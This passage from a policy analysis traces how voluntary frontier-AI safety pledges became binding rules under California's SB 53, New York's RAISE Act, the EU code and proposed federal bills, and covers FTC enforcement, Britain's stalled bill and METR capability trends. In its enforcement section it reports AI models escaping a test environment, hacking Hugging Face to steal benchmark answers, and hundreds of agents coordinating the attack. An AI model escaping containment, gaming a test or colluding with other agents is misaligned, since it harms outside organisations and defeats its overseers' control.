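| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | Describe how the company sets thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Define measurable levels of risk and say which are acceptable |
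| Holding a model back | Don't develop or deploy it if its risks stay above the thresholds | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding on release | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Outside testers | Explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Describe the use of outsiders and report how far they took part | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |

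Both laws kept the thresholds, but California's dropped the promise to hold a model back. A framework under SB 53 could say that executives will read the test results and then decide what to do, and this would seem to satisfy the clause. The law requires a company to follow any stopping rule it writes into its framework, but does not require it to write one.

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a stronger bill called SB 1047. It would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original RAISE bill had a similar ban, but the 2026 amendments removed it. The strictest Seoul commitment, the stopping rule, therefore did not become binding in either state.

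The EU code keeps the stopping rule but lets the company judge whether a risk is acceptable. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it requires the company to send its framework and a report on each covered model to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can ask why the company thought the risk acceptable. The public sees less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce systemic risk.

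California's law stayed close to the Seoul wording on outside testing, while the EU code went further. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The six companies in the 2026 White House accord have since promised to hire outside auditors, which California's law does not require.

SB 53 also added duties that are not in the Seoul text. Developers must report critical incidents and may not punish safety staff who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic risk. The quarterly summaries on internal use matter too, because a company may run a powerful model on its own systems for months before releasing it. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so outsiders will depend on the Office of Emergency Services to read them closely.

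### Where the words came from

SB 53 contains the companies' language, as would be expected if pledges help lawmakers by giving them drafts. Earlier versions of the bill used the term "safety and security protocols". According to the committee's analysis, amendments changed this to "frontier AI frameworks", a name close to the industry's own. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and a process for updates, most of which METR had already found in nearly every company's voluntary framework.

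The rules that Anthropic proposed for the industry in July 2025 are even closer to SB 53. Both require a published framework, a report with each new model, and brief explanations wherever a company blacks out trade secrets or sensitive details. That same month, Wiener announced the amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law. Anthropic and the bill's drafters may therefore have been working from the same discussions, and the resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom.

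The companies' own policies explain more of this move from pledge to law than the Seoul summit does. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the bill already required developers to write a safety protocol. The first responsible scaling policies had appeared five months before the bill. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from government, as President Biden's executive order on AI, since repealed, had used the same figure.

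New York based its law mainly on California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by matching California's text, so counting New York as a second, independent case of a pledge becoming law would overstate the evidence.

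This borrowing also weakened the New York bill. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The amended version cut both by 90 percent. The weak California law gave Hochul a respectable substitute for a stronger bill, which is what critics fear voluntary pledges will do. Without that model, though, she might have vetoed the bill and left New York with no law.

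### What lawmakers gave as their reasons

SB 53 opens with the legislature's findings, one of which reads like a summary of the ratchet strategy. Legislators found that major developers "have already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. Both parts of the finding match what Christiano predicted in 2023.

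This finding is good evidence that the frameworks made the bill easier to defend, but it doesn't show that legislators acted because of them, since a legislature can list whatever reasons help its bill. In other findings, the legislature credits an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a report in June 2025. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". That list doesn't include the White House or Seoul pledges.

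Wiener also attributed the new provisions to the working group in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The group's approach was to let companies design their own precautions while public bodies check the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present this as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing fast. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, also worked on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined Anthropic, so it is not a detached review of the approach.

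If no company had written a safety framework by 2025, a law requiring each developer to publish and follow its own would have been a much stranger proposal. Companies' voluntary frameworks probably explain the form of SB 53 better than they explain why California passed a law.

### Who supported and opposed the bills

If a pledge traps the companies that sign it, they should stop opposing laws that would enforce the same principle. The fight over SB 1047 is an early test, since it peaked in August 2024, three months after Seoul. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, and all three opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and appealing to a competing principle in this way is one of the escapes that Schimmelfennig's theory allows. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.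 Elon Musk, whose company xAI had also signed the commitments, supported the bill.

SB 53 met milder opposition, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including TechNet, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Google and Amazon, both Seoul signatories, belong to several of these groups. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

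The committee listed the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and a state department will make recommendations instead. Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

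In New York, a political fund whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Only Anthropic consistently behaved as the theory of a binding promise predicts, and it had said it favoured regulation before it signed at Seoul. Most of the other signatories kept resisting regulation, though by 2025 they argued more about audits, penalties and who should legislate than about whether safety frameworks were a good idea. Publishing their own frameworks may have contributed slightly to this shift, which may also reflect how little SB 53 required of them.

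### Laws already under way

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, which shows that it was still willing to pass a strict law after the pledges. The bill would have set up a state board, required outside audits, and allowed penalties of 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million to train, those penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

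Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't argue that company pledges made a law unnecessary, but he mentioned guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, and companies had joined the institute's consortium partly to fulfil their White House commitments. This is weak evidence that the pledges helped forestall the law, and his other objections seem to have mattered more.

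The veto led to the expert group, whose report led to SB 53, and the governor's own involvement made it hard for him to reject the bill. This sequence could explain California's law without the White House or Seoul pledges. Wiener was already trying to regulate frontier models, and a weak bill can look moderate after a strong one has been defeated. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the White House commitments. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models and agreed on them in December 2023. The member governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their Seoul commitments, so those commitments can't have produced the Act.

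In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to forestall detailed legal rules for general-purpose models by arguing that developers should follow codes of conduct instead. The Act still imposed binding duties and fines for those models, but the three governments got part of what they wanted, because companies can meet the duties through a code that the companies helped to discuss. Company frameworks may well have influenced that code, since a dozen companies had written frameworks before it came out, but the fines behind it come from a law that was already on its way.

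The tests suggest that the pledges influenced what these laws require more than whether they were passed. The pledges gave lawmakers a practice they could describe, defend and make compulsory. But lawmakers were already trying to legislate, and in California they had started with a stricter proposal.

### Enforcement by December 2026

SB 53's first big test went badly. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

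OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack by an unsupervised model counts if it amounts to a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion of damage.

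Another clause, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois law would require a report of such a breach. The amendments that narrowed reportable incidents in September 2025 may have deprived California of a report less than a year later.

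Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thought choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office had promised "commonsense guardrails" that would help build public trust (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A weak law can reassure people just as a weak pledge can.

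California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks. The quoted statement doesn't mention SB 53, so he may be relying on older laws. If so, the incident is testing California's general powers more than its new ones. A limited search found no lawsuit or fine under SB 53 by early December.

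Duball also reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. SB 53 protects covered staff who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so employees who want the law's protection have to go to one of the listed recipients, even if an evaluator would understand the problem sooner.

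Two of OpenAI's responses support the ratchet. Fortune (2026) reported that, within a month of disclosing the hack, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. This is a case of a company interrupting its work because of a threshold. By then SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, and the company was under intense scrutiny, so it's impossible to say which mattered most.

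OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company may want its rivals to bear the same costs, but that probably doesn't explain the change, because it had already signed its first safety pledge in 2023 and still fought the law in 2025. The hack probably changed its position, though a company under investigation has other reasons to sound cooperative.

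In New York, the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so nobody can have broken it yet. The office that will enforce it can write rules, so New York can fix gaps without passing another law. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a case to go from a first request for information to a penalty. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it didn't propose changing the date from which it could fine these developers.

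California's definitions are also due for review. By 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change which models and companies SB 53 covers, though only the legislature can act on its advice. The committee's analysis warned that, as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model. If a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be trained three times as efficiently, it would need about 0.67 × 10²⁶ and fall outside SB 53, but stay well above the EU's threshold.

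California has also started to build the staff and channels that a stricter law would need. Developers can now submit incident reports and risk summaries confidentially through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* has moved to Cal OES. METR had hoped that voluntary frameworks would give regulators experienced people to hire, although this person came from a university.

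Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. A second step is now before the legislature, a bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 1 December 2026). It comes from a state senator and Attorney General Bonta, the only official who can sue a company under SB 53.

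## AI pledges that have not become law in Washington and London

California and New York have made safety frameworks compulsory, but Congress and the British Parliament have not. The American and British governments helped arrange three of the four main pledges, so their record is a fairly direct test of whether governments that collect promises later legislate. An American president made part of the first pledge binding for a while by executive order.

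### Biden's order and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, a little over three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president demand information from industries important to national security. A company training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

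The order's reporting requirement partly overlapped with the pledge, in which companies had promised to red-team their models and share information about risks. The order didn't require a company to hold back a model that did badly in testing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. The reporting duties had lasted less than fifteen months, and the voluntary commitments remained in place after they ended.

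Because neither president needed votes in Congress, Biden could act quickly and Trump could reverse him just as quickly. Undoing California's SB 53 would take another act of the state legislature, a federal law or a court ruling. For someone who seeks weak commitments now in hope of later enforcement, an executive order is therefore worth much less than a statute, unless the order lasts long enough for legislators to copy it.

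### An attack on state laws, then an invitation

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 came into force three weeks later. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a bill to repeal the order, but all the sponsors his office listed, in both chambers, were Democrats.

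Trump returned to frontier safety in June 2026 with an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful new models before release. Officials had until 1 August to write a framework for testing them. They met the deadline, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House gave no details of the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials didn't publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

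There are good reasons to classify a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But secrecy blocks two of the main ways a weak commitment is supposed to grow stronger, because a senator can't quote a company's promise back to it without knowing what the promise was, and outsiders can't report a breach of a threshold they have never seen. The previews could still give officials experience that a later law would need.

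### 29 September 2026

Alarm about AI had been building in Congress for weeks before the White House accord. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported. Technology executives were also asking for regulation, but their warnings met "political intransigence in Washington", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026).

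The most likely route to a law was a bill under negotiation between Senators Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

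In the second week of September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up the bill before the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

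Later that day Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one objection can stop. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, compared with at most 30 days under Trump's invitation. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

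Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress shouldn't act. Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating hastily and described AI as a race with China.

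At the White House, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch with technology executives. Johnson told reporters afterwards that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to writing a law. He talked about the industry's statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review. A reporter asked Trump why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied. The White House released the signed accord later that day.

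According to Basu, while OpenAI's chief executive was presenting new products that same day, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is right, it is a serious case of decoupling at a company that, within hours of the story, was promising to police itself.

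### Whether the accord displaced the bill

Most of the evidence suggests that Warner's bill would have failed even without the accord, though the timing suits the critics of pledges. Cruz objected before the White House released the text, and none of the reasons Roll Call reported was that the companies had promised enough. The bipartisan talks had stalled before the executives' lunch. The day after blocking Warner's bill, Cruz also blocked one from Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes (Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026)).

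Earlier bills had also made little progress. In 2025 Hawley proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action after the bill went to Cruz's committee on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord. In July 2026 Warner introduced a bill that would have given the National Security Agency access to models at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

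The best evidence for displacement is Johnson's press appearance. A speaker under pressure to legislate could talk about a document instead, which is an example of legitimation. The June invitation may also have helped him, since the government could already say it was testing models. But Johnson had given no sign of wanting a bill and might have found another reason not to act.

By a rough estimate, the accord could have lowered the chance of Warner's bill becoming law by about 2 percentage points. Suppose the bill needed three steps: passage by the Senate, a vote in the House and the president's signature. If each had a one-in-three chance once the previous step had succeeded, the bill had about a 4 percent chance of becoming law. If the accord then halved the chance of a House vote, that fell to about 2 percent. These numbers are guesses, but a pledge can't much reduce the chances of a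 bill that was already unlikely to pass, and it can do more damage when a bill's chances are better.

Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing for the AI safety bill, though he expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### How people judged the accord

The accord had defenders outside the administration. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" that set out a path towards self-regulation of frontier AI, though he added that it left other questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Someone who takes this view can count the accord as a success even if it never becomes binding.

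Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was closer to the ratchet strategy. Before the White House released the accord, he told reporters that the task was to start a process. He said legislators should find out "what sort of self-imposed regs [the companies] think they can operate within", and perhaps move on to certification like that used for quality management. The chemical industry's compulsory audits had little measurable effect, which suggests that the effect of certification would depend largely on what it required.

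Many safety and consumer groups had already rejected voluntary measures as a substitute for law. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called companies' recent transparency commitments "a step forward" but "ultimately only voluntary". They asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute.

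In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary programmes made activists less inclined to seek strict rules. The groups behind the letter, by contrast, had seen several rounds of AI pledges and were asking for more than before. However, they are the organisations least likely to be reassured by pledges, and the letter can't show how many less committed people lost interest.

### What the bills keep and what they trade away

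Members of Congress still drafted laws despite voluntary action by the government and companies. Days after Trump's June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft also followed the passage of a frontier safety bill in Illinois.

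The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks under federal law, and allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. The draft would also have preempted California's law on disclosing training data, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

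Under the draft, states could still have regulated how people use AI, for example in hiring. But the draft would probably have blocked laws like the California bill on "speed limits" for AI development, introduced in December 2026. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but said its protections did not justify preempting state laws.

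Their objection matters for the ratchet because the states had made most of the progress towards binding rules. A federal law can make a pledge binding nationwide and also preempt stricter state rules.

Within two months, the sponsors released a new version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which preempted less and required stronger audits. The June draft had worried Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, but in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

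The July text borrows heavily from voluntary practice and from California. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, the same words as in SB 53. The required topics include risk thresholds, outside assessment and security for model weights, which companies had been writing about since 2023. The bill then goes further than California in several ways:

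- **Minimum content.** A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not comply by promising almost nothing.
- **Audits.** An outside auditor would check every year that the company had followed its framework. The company could pay for the work, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.
- **Licensed verifiers.** The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need assessments from organisations licensed by the government. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky.
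- **Incidents.** Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. That would close the gap that OpenAI's hack exposed in California's law.

The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A 33-day violation could therefore cost more than the $32 million that the company in the earlier example saved by cutting its testing.

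The bill also has weaknesses. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If an assessor multiplied probability by size, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. Officials could also raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it, even if companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. Warner's July bill avoided that problem by defining a frontier model by what it could do (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

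In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act again. On the 19th, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They released a discussion draft around the start of December. This bill is unrelated to one of the same name on abusive images that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) announced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

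*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Voluntary practice it would make compulsory | What it would do to state laws |
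|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Preempt laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks and outside audits | Narrower preemption |
| Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Government safety testing, with details in dispute | Override state AI laws |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Government access before release | Cruz objected that it left the state "patchwork" unaddressed |
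| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Evaluation of advanced models | Leave stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI draft, December 2026 | Evaluation of advanced models | Leave stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Previews before release, turned into licences | Leave stronger state laws in place |

Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, an arrangement that began as an invitation had already come to resemble approval in practice, and legislators were proposing to make it law, as supporters of the ratchet hope. But the summer's hacking incidents may have pushed legislators towards stricter bills regardless of what companies had promised, and members of Congress can propose a strict bill without the votes to pass it.

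### The next Congress

The November elections changed which party will control Congress from January 2027. Three days after the accord, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) had reported that industry leaders were preparing for Democrats to take over. New committee chairs could schedule hearings and votes that Cruz and Johnson did not, though most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

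The accord could therefore do more damage in 2027 than it did in September. Suppose new leaders raise the chance of passage to two in three in each chamber, while the chance that Trump signs stays at one in three. A strict bill then has about a 15 percent chance of becoming law. If having his own accord makes Trump half as likely to sign, the chance falls to about 7 percent. The accord could also make him more likely to sign, because he has already signed a document saying that codifying its steps may make sense. If opponents of the new bills cite the accord as a reason not to pass them, that would suggest it is doing damage. Cruz did not cite it that way in the reported debate.

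### When a broken promise is against the law

Until Congress acts, federal officials can use the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out a three-part test for deception. A company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, judged from the point of view of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or do.

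Suppose an AI company says on its product page that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outside expert has seen. A hospital choosing between two products might well rely on that claim, so the agency would have a good case. Its case would be much weaker if the company had made only a vague promise to "prioritise" safety research.

Such cases are harder to bring over AI pledges. The companies made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments, so the agency might have to show that consumers heard about them and cared. Hedged wording also leaves the agency little to enforce, as when the 2026 accord says companies "will aim" to meet its deadline for board committees. And a company can announce that it is withdrawing a promise before it acts differently. Customers who relied on the old version might complain, but deception law doesn't generally force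 a company to keep a safety policy forever.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It negotiates or wins an order that forbids the conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private while repeatedly allowing it to become public. Facebook accepted a 20-year order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This was a form of hardening, since a broken public promise led to an enforceable duty, but the penalty came almost eight years after the first accusation.

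In an AI safety investigation that began in summer 2026, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

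These demands show that, without a new law, the government can compel AI companies to provide evidence, which outside groups auditing the pledges could not do. But a demand for evidence does not establish that anyone broke a promise, and nothing reported so far shows that the agency is mainly concerned with a breach of the White House or Seoul commitments. If it brings a case, the risk for the ratchet is that other companies respond with vaguer promises, as they might under SB 53.

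Officials could use the FTC's statutory ban on deception to attack state AI rules as well as to hold companies to their promises. Trump's December 2025 order told the agency to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

### Britain's missing bill

The British government did more than any other to make AI pledges an international practice. It held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand, and co-hosted the Seoul summit six months later. It also set up a public institute that tests models with the companies' cooperation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued shortly before the Bletchley summit that Britain should not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand.

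The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That July, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which set out its programme, that it would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would make the existing voluntary agreements on testing legally binding, in effect describing the ratchet strategy as government policy.

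Britain still had no such law in December 2026. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year while ministers planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither reason for delay was that the companies' pledges had made a law unnecessary.

In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British members of Parliament from several parties had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly providing information about its safety tests. This was close to the rhetorical entrapment that Schimmelfennig described. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The politicians could cite the text of the commitments, but no British regulator had the legal power to decide who was right.

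## How long hardening takes compared with forecasts of AI progress

SB 53 came into force a little over 19 months after companies signed the Seoul commitments, and about 29 months after the first White House commitments. In the four case histories from other industries, hardening took between 3.8 and about 32 years. The AI pledges that have hardened have therefore done so quickly by historical standards.

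| Place | Binding step | Months since July 2023 | Months since Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties apply, August 2025 | 24 | 14 |
| California | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 29 | 19 |
| European Union | Fines possible, August 2026 | 36 | 26 |
| New York | RAISE Act in force, January 2027 | 41 | 31 |
| US Congress and British Parliament | None by early December 2026 | 40 so far | 30 so far |

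The European figures make the pledges look more effective than they were, because the AI Act was under way before companies signed anything. Averaging only the completed cases would also understate how long hardening takes, because it would leave out Congress and Parliament, which have not yet made the pledges binding.

### What a 20-month wait means for AI

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 47-fold (20 ÷ 3.6 = 5.56 doublings) in 20 months, roughly the gap between Seoul and SB 53.

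The last 20 months were almost that fast. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR used newer and harder tasks for the second figure, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 7-fold, 10-fold and 23-fold respectively in 20 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But if the doubling time were 3.6 months, a 10 percent error in either direction would mean 20-month growth of between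 33-fold and 72-fold.

A time horizon 47 times as long doesn't make AI 47 times as dangerous. The tasks in METR's regular test suite are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do all the intellectual work a person could do in two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

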